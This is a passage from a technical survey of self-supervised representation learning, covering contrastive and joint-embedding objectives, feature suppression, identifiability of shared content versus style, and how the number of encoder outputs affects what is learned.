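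The argument depends on the views sharing everything relevant to the task, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows the task in advance. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) warns that a later task may need the factors that the objective treats as nuisance.

### When only one view has the information

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculate the cost. For a task T and a minimal sufficient code z of view v₁,

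I(z;T) = I(v₁;T) − I(v₁;T|v₂).

The last term is the information about the task that v₁ has and v₂ lacks, and the code loses all of it. If the views are a video and its soundtrack, the information they share may be enough to identify a person but not to follow an object across the screen. If the views are renderings of a scene in different hues, the code would be useless for naming the colour of a teapot in the scene.

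To restore some of this information, Wang and colleagues added a reconstruction term to SimCLR. They trained the model on CIFAR-10 and tested linear classifiers on that dataset and others. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10, from 85.76% to 85.78%, but it rose from 42.8% to 54.2% on photographs of flowers and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. The gain on flowers is roughly what the theorem would predict, because random recolouring makes much of an image's colour private to each view, and colour is useful for identifying flowers.

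The experiment doesn't prove that private information caused the gains. A second version of the method, which reconstructed nothing and only pushed noisy codes further apart, did equally well on flowers (54.1%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added terms also help the encoder extract shared information early in training. When they trained on the much larger ImageNet, the gains shrank to about one percentage point on flowers and traffic signs.

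Training with labels can cause the same loss of information. When Wang and colleagues added the second version of their term to the training of a supervised classifier on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 93.2%, while its accuracy on flowers rose from 46.1% to 53.2%.

### When an easy feature crowds out the others

Contrastive encoders can also lose information that both views contain, a problem researchers call feature suppression. In the digit videos, when the two views shared the background as well as the digit and its position, the error rate for identifying the digit rose from 14.5% to 88.8%, about as bad as guessing.

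The encoder may neglect the digit because it can solve the matching test from the background alone. Picking one partner out of 256 candidates takes about 8 bits. A background drawn from thousands of photographs supplies more than that, whereas the class of the digit supplies at most 3.3 bits. Once the encoder recognises the background, learning the digit hardly lowers the loss. Tian and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they did not test it separately. Sharing the digit between views can also reduce what the codes retain about its position, even though position seems easier to learn. The error in locating the digit from the codes was 13.7 pixels when the views shared digit and position, compared with 4.0 when they shared position alone.

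Other experiments create the problem deliberately. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen (2020) built datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could weaken or completely prevent the learning of others. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports adding a different watermark to the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero because the watermark alone was enough to match two views of the same image. Without watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

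Lowering the loss does not necessarily make an encoder keep a given feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any feature, an encoder that ignores it and an encoder that distinguishes its values can both reach the minimum of InfoNCE. The proof allows the encoder to be any function, so which solution a real network reaches depends on its architecture and training. Contrastive learning therefore does not necessarily keep everything the views share, only enough to tell a view's partner from the other candidates.

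Most remedies make the easy feature less useful for the matching test. Stronger alterations can remove the feature from one of the views, as random recolouring does with colour, but Chen notes that existing alterations are not always enough. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes methods that choose more similar candidates. For example, if all 256 images have the same background, the background no longer identifies the partner.

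### When joint embedding or reconstruction wins

Contrastive learning is one kind of joint embedding, a family of methods that bring the codes of two views together without reconstructing the data. Some of these methods, such as BYOL and DINO, prevent all codes from becoming identical through the design of the network rather than by comparing different images. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly what joint embedding and reconstruction each learn when the encoder is linear.

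Let v again be the variance of a component, and let a be the variance that random alterations add to it in each view. Reconstruction still ranks components by v²/(v + a). Joint embedding ranks them by v/(v + a), the correlation between a component's values in two views, much as in canonical correlation analysis. Joint embedding therefore ranks components only by their stability across views, while reconstruction also favors those with more variance.

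Invented numbers show how each can go wrong:

| Component | v | a | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strong nuisance | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Weak nuisance | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When one latent dimension must hold either the content or the strong nuisance, reconstruction keeps the nuisance and joint embedding keeps the content. When the choice is between the content and the weak nuisance, reconstruction keeps the content, and joint embedding keeps the nuisance because the alterations barely change it.

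When the content is a single component, Van Assel and colleagues' result means that reconstruction works with less carefully chosen alterations than joint embedding if the nuisance has less variance than the content, and the reverse holds if it has more. In either case, more data cannot make up for badly chosen alterations, because the number of examples does not appear in the scores. More data can help in supervised learning, where images with the same label show which variations are irrelevant.

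Results on photographs are consistent with the rule for strong nuisances. Van Assel and colleagues compared representations on ImageNet images with increasing amounts of pixelation, noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The three systems differ in more than their objectives, so the gap supports the theory only indirectly.

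A more closely matched comparison complicates the rule, because the more accurate method depended on how the photographs were masked. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained encoders to predict the hidden parts of photographs from the visible parts. Some predicted the pixels, and others predicted a representation of the hidden parts produced by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. When the masks hid randomly scattered patches, predicting pixels gave 55.1% accuracy and predicting representations gave 40.8%. When they hid four large blocks, predicting pixels gave 59.8% and predicting representations gave 64.3%.

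The photographs contained the same nuisances under both masks, so nuisance strength can't explain why the winner changed. Xie and Alanwar propose that a small hidden patch can be filled in by smooth interpolation from its surroundings. An encoder that helps produce its own targets can settle on representations that are easy to interpolate, whereas pixel targets are fixed. In a large hidden block, interpolation fails and the encoder has to recognise what the picture shows. When they tested this by replacing the moving targets with those of a fixed network, the difference between scattered and block masks shrank from 19 percentage points to 1.5.

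Joint embedding is the better choice when nuisances are strong, provided the views or masks leave no easy shortcut. Reconstruction is safer when nuisances are weak and little is known about which alterations would help remove them. Reconstruction methods may also handle strong noise if they model it explicitly. In a small simulated system, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found that an autoencoder with separate variables for signal and noise could outperform prediction of representations. It is still unknown whether this works for nonlinear, high-dimensional data.

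## When shared content can be recovered: the case of a known size

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two views share some factors exactly, then under certain assumptions a contrastive encoder with the right number of outputs recovers all of the shared factors (the content) and none of the others (the style). Their proof uses the number of latent dimensions in two places.

### Content, style and two views

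In the model, c stands for the n_c content factors, s for the style factors and r for the mixing function. The two views are

x = r(c, s) and x′ = r(c, s′).

The new style s′ differs from s in some or all of its factors.

Earlier theories of this kind usually assumed independent factors. Here the content factors may be correlated with each other, and content may influence style. In the scenes with seven kinds of object, for example, an object's kind influences its rotation, and hares tend to match the hue of their surroundings.

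The theorem needs three assumptions. The mixing function must be invertible, and both it and its inverse must be smooth. Almost every combination of factor values must be possible. Finally, every style factor must change in some of the pairs, and the factors that change together must be able to take any values in a small region around their old ones.

The last assumption rules out changes with a fixed relationship to each other. For example, if the object always moved left by exactly as much as the spotlight moved right, the sum of their positions would never change. An encoder could then keep this sum, even though both positions count as style.

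An encoder f block-identifies the content if f(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The code then contains everything about the content, because h is invertible, and nothing else, because h does not depend on s. If seven factors are shared, each of the seven outputs may still be a blend of all seven. Distances between scenes may also change. Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that recovering distances requires pairs in which every factor varies, and pairs with fixed content never meet that condition.

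### The theorem and its proof

Let the encoder have exactly n_c outputs, each between 0 and 1, so that every code is a point in an n_c-dimensional cube. Training minimises misalignment minus entropy:

L(f) = E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² − H(f(x)).

The differential entropy H measures how widely the codes spread. It is 0 when they fill the cube evenly and negative otherwise. InfoNCE approximates the objective L when it compares each view with many others. The theorem is that every smooth encoder that minimises L block-identifies the content.

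The proof first constructs an encoder that minimizes the loss. With one content factor, the encoder can undo the mixing function to find c and then output its percentile, the share of scenes with a lower value. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With more content factors, the second output is the percentile of the second factor among scenes with the same value of the first, and so on. These codes fill the cube evenly, so their entropy H is 0. The misalignment is also 0 because the two views have the same content. Neither the misalignment nor −H can be negative, so the minimum of L is 0. Any other encoder that reaches this minimum must also give both views the same code and fill the cube evenly.

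The next step is to show that such a code depends only on the content, not on the style. Suppose that at some setting of the factors the code changed with the hue of the ground. Because the functions are smooth, slightly lower and slightly higher hues would have different codes at that setting and at all settings close to it. By the second and third assumptions, pairs of views with such hues have a probability above zero, so the average misalignment would be positive, which contradicts the first step.

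The last step is to show that h is invertible. Suppose there is one content factor, and h rises and then falls, so that two content values share a code. Near the turning point h would be almost flat, so it would map many content values to a narrow range of codes. The codes would then not be evenly spread, so h cannot change direction.

When there are several content factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on a proposition by Zimmermann and colleagues. An even spread rules out folds in any number of dimensions. But with two or more dimensions, a map can overlap itself without folding, as the ramp of a multi-storey car park does when seen from above. The proof seems to need another mild assumption to rule out such overlap, such as that codes approach the faces of the cube as the content approaches the limits of its range.

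The proof uses the known content size in its first and last steps. Smooth functions of n_c content factors can fill a cube of n_c dimensions but not one of more dimensions, so the perfect solution would not exist if the encoder had more than n_c outputs. With fewer than n_c outputs, Brouwer's theorem rules out an invertible h. The argument that excludes style depends only on the agreement between the two codes, not on the content size.

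Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove a version for encoders that are invertible by construction, such as normalizing flows. These encoders cannot lose information, so they need no entropy term. Aligning their first n_c outputs is enough, though the designer still has to know n_c.

### A simulation with ten factors

To test the theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data from five content factors and five style factors, using a fixed random neural network as the mixing function. They used InfoNCE to train an encoder with five outputs on pairs of views. Then they fitted a flexible model to predict the true factors from the encoder's outputs and measured R², the share of the factors' variance that the model explained.

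| Chance that each style factor changes | Correlation within content and within style | Style depends on content | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The codes contained nearly all the content in every setting. Even a linear predictor recovered it with an R² of 0.97 or more, although the theorem allows h to be any invertible function.

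The style scores need not contradict the theorem, because a code that contains only content can still predict some of the style if style depends on content. For example, if a style factor is the sum of a content factor and independent noise of equal variance, such a code has a style R² of 0.5. The score of 0.80 is therefore compatible with perfect block-identification. Comparing it with the score of a predictor that receives the true content would show whether the code contained any additional style.

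The score of 0.37 needs a different explanation, because content and style were independent in that setting. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to correlations among the content factors, which let three outputs capture nearly all the content. The encoder seems to have used its spare capacity for style. Five correlated factors still have five dimensions unless one is an exact function of the others, so an encoder at the exact minimum of L would contain no style. The result shows that a trained encoder can behave as if the content had fewer than n_c dimensions. It does not refute the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

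### Rendered images

In the second experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues used the scenes with seven kinds of object and made pairs of views in two ways. They either changed some of the factors and rendered the scene again, as the theory assumes, or altered the pixels of a finished image, as people do with photographs. The content size for pixel alterations is unknown, so they gave the encoder eight outputs throughout. They report that the results mostly did not depend on this choice.

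The table shows how well the codes predicted three properties of the scene. For the kind of object, guessing would score about 0.14.

| How the two views differ | Kind of object | Hue of the ground | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
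| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Rendered again with new hues and positions | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Rendered again with new rotations | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

None of these changes alters the kind of object shown, such as a teapot or a hare, so it should always count as content. The codes identified it perfectly whenever the scenes were rendered again. With pixel alterations, they identified it reliably only when crops and colour distortion were combined. With small crops alone, the views could easily be matched by the hue of the ground, and the encoder learned only that hue. Adding colour distortion made the hue useless for matching.

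Colour distortion alone may have failed because it breaks the assumptions. It produces colour combinations that the rendering program cannot, because the program varies only hue. The altered images therefore contain factors that the model lacks, and the encoder may use any of these that both views share. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that pixel alterations tend to change several factors in a correlated way, which can violate the third assumption.

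The rotation scores are a problem for the theorem even when the scenes were rendered again. When hues and positions changed, rotation was the only continuous factor that the views always shared, so by the theorem the codes should have contained all of it. The score was 0.34, barely higher than the 0.28 when rotation changed between views. Because the kind of object influences rotation, a code containing only the kind of object could produce scores this high. The encoder had probably learned to recognise the object but learned little about how it was turned.

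In these experiments, the encoder excluded style more reliably than it kept all the content. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because it requires continuous factors and the kind of object is discrete. The missing content also fits the earlier finding that contrastive encoders often keep only enough information to pick out the right partner.

### What "shared" has to mean

The theorem assumes that either view alone determines the content exactly. This is much stronger than assuming that the views are correlated. Peter Gács and János Körner defined the stronger kind of sharing in 1973. For two discrete variables X and Y, their common information is

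K(X;Y) = max H(W), where W = φ(X) = ψ(Y).

Here H is the ordinary entropy in bits, and φ and ψ are any two functions. If one person sees only X and another sees only Y, K is the most information they can both compute while always getting the same answer.

Karakasis and Saad illustrate common information with two traffic cameras that use different labels. If one camera labels a vehicle "car" whenever the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV", either label is enough to identify it as a light vehicle. Only the second camera's labels distinguish sedans from SUVs, so that distinction is not common information.

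A little noise can reduce K to zero. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. X = 0 can occur with either value of Y, so φ(0) must equal both ψ(0) and ψ(1). The same is true of φ(1), so W is constant and K = 0. The mutual information, however, is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

The same happens with continuous data. If two normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.99, their mutual information is about 2.8 bits, but their common information is zero. Karakasis and Saad state more generally that, under mild conditions, K is above zero only if some function of X and some function of Y have a correlation of exactly 1.

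Aaron Wyner proposed a weaker notion in 1975. When two microphones record the same speaker, each adds its own noise, so neither recording determines the voice exactly. But the voice explains why the recordings are similar, and once it is known, one recording gives no further information about the other. Wyner's common information is the least information such an explanation can contain about the two variables. It is never less than the mutual information, and for the unreliable copy of the coin flip it is 0.99 bits.

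The theorem's objective resembles the definition of Gács and Körner, since it requires the two codes to agree exactly and then to have as much entropy as possible. The theorem therefore does not cover data with noise in every shared factor. In the controlled test by Gulati and colleagues, the hidden numbers behind the two views were only correlated, so there was no content in the strict sense, yet the contrastive encoders still found the shared dimensions. Useful learning evidently does not require the exact sharing that the proof assumes.

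Some related theorems also require the size to be known. Karakasis and Saad describe one by Lyu and colleagues, which assumes that the numbers of shared and private factors are known. It shows that the shared factors can be recovered, and the private ones too if all the groups of factors are independent. If the numbers aren't known, the method may treat shared factors as private. In practice, Lyu and colleagues choose the sizes by testing several on held-out data.

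### Many partly overlapping views

Two views can depend on different factors. For example, an X-ray shows a broken bone, a magnetic resonance scan shows the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood sample may show an infection. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to any number of views, each of which depends on some of the factors through its own mixing function.

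Their main example has six factors and four views. View 1 lacks factor 6, view 2 lacks factor 4, view 3 lacks factor 5 and view 4 lacks factor 3. Which factors count as content depends on which views are compared. Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, while all four views share only factors 1 and 2.

The earlier result holds almost unchanged for any one group of views. Encoders recover the group's shared factors if they have as many outputs as there are shared factors and minimise a loss equal to the misalignment between all pairs of views minus the entropy of the codes. But four views form 11 groups of two or more, and each group would need its own encoders and a known content size.

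A second theorem avoids this with a single encoder per view. For each group, a selector made of zeros and ones picks the outputs that the group shares. Selectors that picked nothing would align perfectly, so the method uses the solutions that pick the most outputs among those that minimise the main objective. The designer no longer has to know any content size, but must know the number of factors behind each view, because each encoder must have exactly that many outputs (five in the example). Finding the best selectors is also difficult, and Yao and colleagues suggest treating the content sizes as settings to tune.

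Comparing groups of views can separate factors that a single pair leaves mixed. Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and views 1 and 3 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the two codes together isolate factors 1, 2 and 3. They also isolate factor 5, but only if it is independent of factors 1, 2 and 3. Factors 1 and 2 appear in every view, so no comparison of this kind can separate them.

In simulations with independent factors, the codes predicted the shared factors with R² close to 1 and the others with R² close to 0. Yao and colleagues also trained encoders on two images and a caption together, and matched earlier results for pairs of images and images with captions. In that experiment, they specified which outputs each group shared. On the rendered teapots, their method scored 0.30 out of 1 for representing separate factors in separate outputs, compared with 0.09 for a method based on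 autoencoders.

### A test on a real optical system

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated data. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the method of Yao and colleagues on a physical device whose factors they controlled. In this "light tunnel", a lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. Five numbers determine the state of the device: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

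The researchers collected 60,000 observations and divided the measurements into four views. The camera images depend on all five factors. A set of light and current sensors depends only on the three brightness levels, and two other sensors each measure the angle of one filter. The content shared with the images is therefore three numbers for the first set of sensors and one number for each angle sensor. Gamella and colleagues specified which outputs were shared, so the method didn't have to infer the content size.

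The method consistently recovered the three brightness levels from the images and the light sensors, even though different lamp settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates the assumption of an invertible mixing function. It failed to recover either angle, although the angles look easier to recover because each angle sensor's reading is a simple linear function of the angle. The encoders for the angle sensors worked well, but the image encoder failed to extract the angles.

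Noise can't be the main reason for the failure. The theorem requires the views to share the angles exactly, which noise could prevent, so Gamella and colleagues replaced the measurements with the output of a noise-free simulator. The method did about as well as on the real data.

The failure may be due to how the angles appear in the images. Image brightness depends mainly on the difference between the two angles, and the individual angles show up only in reflections around the edge. Gamella and colleagues suggest that such information is hard to learn without labels, though they cannot rule out that a different architecture or more data would help. When they trained a network with the same architecture on labelled images, it recovered both angles reliably.

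## What happens when the latent dimension is too small or too large

The 2021 theorem covers encoders with exactly as many outputs as content dimensions. Nobody knows that number for photographs, so designers have to guess it. An encoder with too few outputs loses content. If it has too many, some training methods fill the spare outputs with style and others leave them unused.

### Too few outputs

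Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated their simulation, which had five content factors and five style factors, with different numbers of encoder outputs. With a single output and independent factors, the content R² was about 0.2. They describe such a code as a lower-dimensional mixture of the content.

Encoders that combine the factors differently can have the same average score of 0.2. An encoder that outputs one of the five factors exactly scores 1 on that factor and 0 on the other four, which averages to 0.2. An encoder that outputs the sum of all five scores 0.2 on each if the factors have equal variance.

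The training objective, misalignment minus entropy, doesn't determine which shared factors the encoder keeps when it has too few outputs for all of them. In the rendered scenes whose views differ only in hue, the views share seven factors, but the encoder has three outputs. If it outputs percentiles of the three position coordinates, the loss is 0, the lowest possible value. Percentiles of the three rotation factors, or of three blends of all seven factors, also give 0. The objective ensures that the code contains no style, but which content survives depends in practice on the network, the training and which factors best distinguish the true partner from the other candidates.

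When the content factors were correlated, an encoder with one output had a content R² of about 0.4, and one with three outputs had a content R² of nearly 1. The higher score doesn't mean that the three outputs block-identified all five factors, because von Kügelgen and colleagues drew the covariances from a distribution under which the weakest of the five directions typically has less than 1% of the variance. An encoder can miss that direction completely and its R² will hardly change.

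### The rank of the matching score

Contrastive encoders usually compare two codes by their dot product, and this puts another limit on small codes. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, start from the ideal score for a pair of views x and y:

s(x,y) = τ log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

The fraction is how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance, and τ is the temperature. The encoders can only produce scores of the form f(x)·g(y), where f and g have d outputs each.

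The ideal scores form a table with a row for every x and a column for every y. Dot products of d-dimensional representations can only produce tables whose rows are all weighted sums of the same d rows, so their rank is at most d. If the ideal table has a higher rank, some error is unavoidable. The best approximation keeps the table's d largest singular values, much as PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the increase in the contrastive loss is at most proportional to the sum of the squared singular values left out.

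The rank is easy to bound when every pair belongs to one of K hidden classes, x reveals the class, and x and y vary independently within a class. Only the class of x then helps to predict y, so all the rows for one class are identical. The table has at most K different rows, so its rank is at most K and K outputs are enough. One encoder can output 1 for the class of x and 0 for every other class. The other can output, for each class, the logarithm of the factor by which observing y multiplies that class's probability.

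Li and colleagues tested this with eight classes and views of 16 numbers each. They measured how well a linear predictor could recover the class quantities from the codes. Recovery improved as the number of outputs increased to about eight, then levelled off.

The class label takes at most three bits and adds nothing to the intrinsic dimension. Two of the eight outputs would be enough to give the right class the highest score if the codes for the eight classes were evenly spaced around a circle. The other six are for reproducing the exact scores.

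The levelling-off was clear because x almost always revealed the class. Another test had only two classes, but each view was a single noisy number. The ideal table then has infinite rank, although its singular values shrink quickly. The table shows how far the trained encoders' loss was above the ideal.

| Outputs | Loss above the ideal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.00046 |
| 4 | 0.000019 |
| 8 | 0.0000092 |

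The second output reduced the excess loss by a factor of about 20, even though each view had a data dimension of 1. An overcomplete code was better here because a dot product is a restrictive way to compare codes.

The guarantees are much weaker for data without such structure. If the ideal score has no abrupt changes but is otherwise arbitrary, and the smaller view has 10 numbers, halving the guaranteed error takes about 32 times as many outputs. This is an upper bound, and Li and colleagues suggest that moderate dimensions work in practice because real data has a simpler structure.

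### Why spare outputs fill with style

When the encoders in the 2021 simulation had more than five outputs, the extra outputs encoded style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that encoding style increases the entropy of the codes.

Suppose there is one content factor and the encoder has two outputs, so codes are points in a square. If the code depends only on the content, all codes lie on a curve, which has no area. The entropy of codes spread evenly over a region is the logarithm of the region's area, so codes spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and width t have an entropy of log t, which falls without limit as the strip narrows to a curve. A code that contains only content therefore has an entropy of minus infinity and an infinite loss.

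The same happens whenever d is greater than n_c. The solution that is ideal when d equals n_c becomes the worst possible one with even one extra output. The data contain only content and style, so the encoder has to use style to give the codes width in the extra dimensions.

How much style it uses depends on a trade-off. Let the spare output be a·s, where s is a style factor and a is its amplitude, and let v be the mean squared change in s between views. The spare output adds a²v to the misalignment and log a to the entropy. If the objective gives misalignment a weight of w, the encoder has to minimise

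w·a²·v − log a.

The derivative, 2wav − 1/a, is zero when

a² = 1/(2wv).

A larger w or v makes the amplitude smaller but never zero. At this amplitude, the spare output adds ½ + ½ log(2wv) to the loss. Among style factors with the same spread, the loss is therefore lowest when the encoder uses the one that changes least between views.

For example, suppose hue is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and drawn independently for each view. Then v is 1/6 and a² is 3/w. The theorem's objective has w = 1, which gives an amplitude of about 1.7. This is larger than the cube's side length of 1, so the best encoder would use the whole spare output for hue. Reducing the amplitude to 0.1 would require w = 300.

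InfoNCE only approximates this objective, and the difference matters for hue. It measures spread by comparing codes with each other, and it barely separates codes that are closer together than about √τ. A flat set of codes therefore has a finite loss. For the similarity measure in the simulation, which is the negative squared distance, adding a weak and independent style output changes the InfoNCE loss by about

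a²(v − 2σ²)/τ,

where σ² is the variance of the style factor. Two independent values of s differ by 2σ² in mean square, so the loss falls only if the style values in the two views are correlated. Encoding a hue that is new in each view would not reduce the loss at any amplitude.

In the simulation, the views' styles were correlated because each new style value came from a distribution centred on the old one, so the encoder could use style to help match the views. After encoding what the views shared exactly, it could use its spare outputs to encode style, which they shared approximately.

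### When training also sets the temperature

Some contrastive methods adjust the temperature τ during training. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with captions, does this but keeps τ at or above 0.01. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, prove that under certain conditions the intrinsic dimension of the best codes equals the number of dimensions the views share, however many outputs the encoders have.

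The proof rules out codes with too many dimensions by averaging. If the code for x depends on something that y doesn't share, we can replace the code with its average over all inputs that have the same shared part. The average score of true partners stays the same, because the partner contains no information about what was averaged away. The penalty for similarity to wrong candidates falls, so the original code cannot have been the best.

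Codes with too few dimensions lose information at fine resolution. With 100 steps along each dimension, a two-dimensional code can distinguish 10,000 cases and a one-dimensional code only 100. Codes need to be compared at finite resolutions because any two continuous codes that agree perfectly have infinite mutual information. Their InfoNCE loss also goes to minus infinity as the temperature falls to zero, so the loss alone can't rank them.

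The theorem assumes unlimited data and encoders that can compute any measurable function. It also assumes that some pair of encoders agrees exactly on every true pair while capturing as much of the shared information as possible. This last assumption may not hold in the 2021 simulation, where the correlated styles add information that perfectly matching codes leave out.

The definition of intrinsic dimension also has a gap. Taken literally, it allows two numbers to be combined into one by interleaving their digits, so every non-constant code would count as one-dimensional. The theorem seems to need an additional condition, such as continuity.

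Gui and colleagues first tested the theorem on views of 20 numbers each, two of which were shared. Encoders with three outputs learned codes with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2, and the temperature fell towards zero. This is weak evidence, because the theorem also implies that the best codes all have the same length. Three-dimensional codes of equal length lie on the surface of a sphere, which is two-dimensional regardless of how many numbers the views share.

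In their next, more convincing test, the views shared five numbers and the encoders had up to 20 outputs. Both the estimated dimension and the accuracy of matching new pairs levelled off once there were more than five outputs, and the estimate approached 5. The result was similar when one view contained distorted versions of the shared numbers, such as their cubes or the logarithms of their squares.

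However, the views in these tests differed only in independent noise. Encoding such noise raises the InfoNCE loss at any temperature, so the tests don't show whether lowering the temperature also removes correlated style.

The third test used measurements of 30,672 bone marrow cells. One view had 200 numbers for each cell's gene activity, and the other had 24 for its surface proteins. Gui and colleagues varied the number of outputs from 1 to 29. Accuracy at identifying cell types and matching the two views levelled off at about 10 outputs, and the estimated dimension never exceeded 10. The true shared dimension is unknown, and neighbour-based estimates like this one tend to be too low.

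Gulati and colleagues' encoders used four of their 64 outputs on views that were only correlated, which gives some further support. But unused outputs are sometimes harmful. An encoder can stop using dimensions it needs, which researchers call dimensional collapse.

### Whether the two results agree

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found style in the spare outputs, while Gui and colleagues found that spare outputs did not increase the dimension of the codes. One way to reconcile these results is to treat 1/τ as the weight w, since InfoNCE divides the misalignment by τ. This is an interpretation, and neither paper proves it. The amplitude formula then becomes

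a² = τ/(2v).

The 2021 simulation fixed the temperature τ at 1, so the style kept a substantial amplitude. If training lowers τ towards zero, the style's amplitude also goes to zero, and the codes flatten until they have only n_c dimensions. Some style remains at any temperature above zero. At CLIP's minimum of 0.01, a style factor with v = 0.5 would still have an amplitude of 0.1.

The fixed temperature may also matter less than it appears. The simulation didn't limit the size of the codes, and doubling the codes has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. The encoder could therefore enlarge the content part without increasing the misalignment, and leave the style part small by comparison.

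If so, part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Gui and colleagues' estimator would hardly be affected by a direction in which the codes vary much less than the distance between neighbours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rescaled every output to the same variance before predicting the factors, which can make a faint style signal easy to detect. The same codes could then appear five-dimensional in the first test and still show style in the second. Applying both measurements to the same encoder would check this.

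### Recovering content and style when both sizes are unknown

The entropy term is meant to stop all codes from becoming identical, but it also creates pressure to encode style. Shrestha and Fu instead prevent identical codes by requiring the complete code to determine the data point. This requirement doesn't penalize a code for being flat, so its outputs can be redundant.

They also work without paired views. Their data come from several domains, such as photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and nothing indicates which cat has the same pose as which dog. The content, here the pose, has the same distribution in every domain, whereas the distribution of the style, here the animal's appearance, varies. The encoder has a content part and a style part, and has to meet three conditions:

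- different data points have different codes;
- the content part has the same distribution in every domain;
- the content part is independent of the style part within each domain.

Among the encoders that meet them, training selects one whose style part has as few non-zero outputs as possible.

Shrestha and Fu prove that the content part is then an invertible function of the content, and the style part an invertible function of the style. Both parts only have to be at least as large as the true sizes. The proof assumes that content and style are independent, a stricter assumption than that of the 2021 theorem, which allows content to influence style. It also assumes that the styles differ enough between domains, though as few as two domains can suffice. Any set of factor combinations that isn't defined by content alone must have a different probability in at least two domains.

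The sparsity requirement prevents content from leaking into the style part. Suppose there are three content factors and two style factors, and the style part has ten outputs. An encoder could set the content part to a constant and put all five factors in the style part. This solution meets the other three conditions, because a constant has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of everything. But it needs about five active style outputs, while the correct solution needs two. Style cannot leak into the content part in the same way, because the distribution of the content part would then differ between domains.

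Shrestha and Fu remark that the 2021 proof essentially shows that content can be learned from paired views without knowing its size. This is true only of the step that excludes style, since codes that match exactly contain no style at any width. When the encoder is too wide, the entropy term in the full objective gives those codes an infinite loss.

To test the method, they trained image generators with 384 content dimensions and 128 style dimensions on photographs of animals and faces. Without the sparsity penalty, changing the content part hardly changed the animal's pose, as expected if the style part had encoded everything. With the penalty, both parts visibly affected the images.

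They also compared their generator with I-GAN, an earlier method, by holding the content part fixed, changing the style part, and measuring how much the images differed.

| Photographs | Style diversity, I-GAN | Style diversity, Shrestha and Fu |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, 3 domains | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Faces, 2 domains | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Faces, 7 domains | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The two methods produced about equally realistic images. A generator that kept everything in its style part would also score highly on diversity, so a high score doesn't show that content and style were separated correctly. The true factors of the photographs are unknown. The experiments also replaced the count of non-zero outputs with a penalty on their sizes and did not require different images to have different codes. The theorem is therefore much better established than its application to photographs.

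### Rendered images

Style leakage was less of a problem in the 2021 experiments on rendered images, where the results mostly did not depend on the number of outputs. This suggests that the number of outputs was not the main reason the codes lacked some of the content.

Measurements of an earlier layer support this. The network computed 100 numbers just before its eight outputs, and the researchers tested how well each layer predicted the factors. The table gives the results for views that differed only in hue.

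| Factor | Shared by the views? | Eight outputs | 100 numbers before them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third position coordinate | yes | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Rotation (average) | yes | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Spotlight position | yes | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hue of the ground | no | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Hue of the spotlight | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The earlier layer contained much more of the content and little more of the style. The last step had discarded shared information, probably because the matching test did not require it, as von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest. Adding outputs does not help if using them does not lower the loss. People who train contrastive encoders often discard the final outputs and use an earlier layer as the representation, and these results give one reason for doing so.

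### Scores that mislead when the sizes differ

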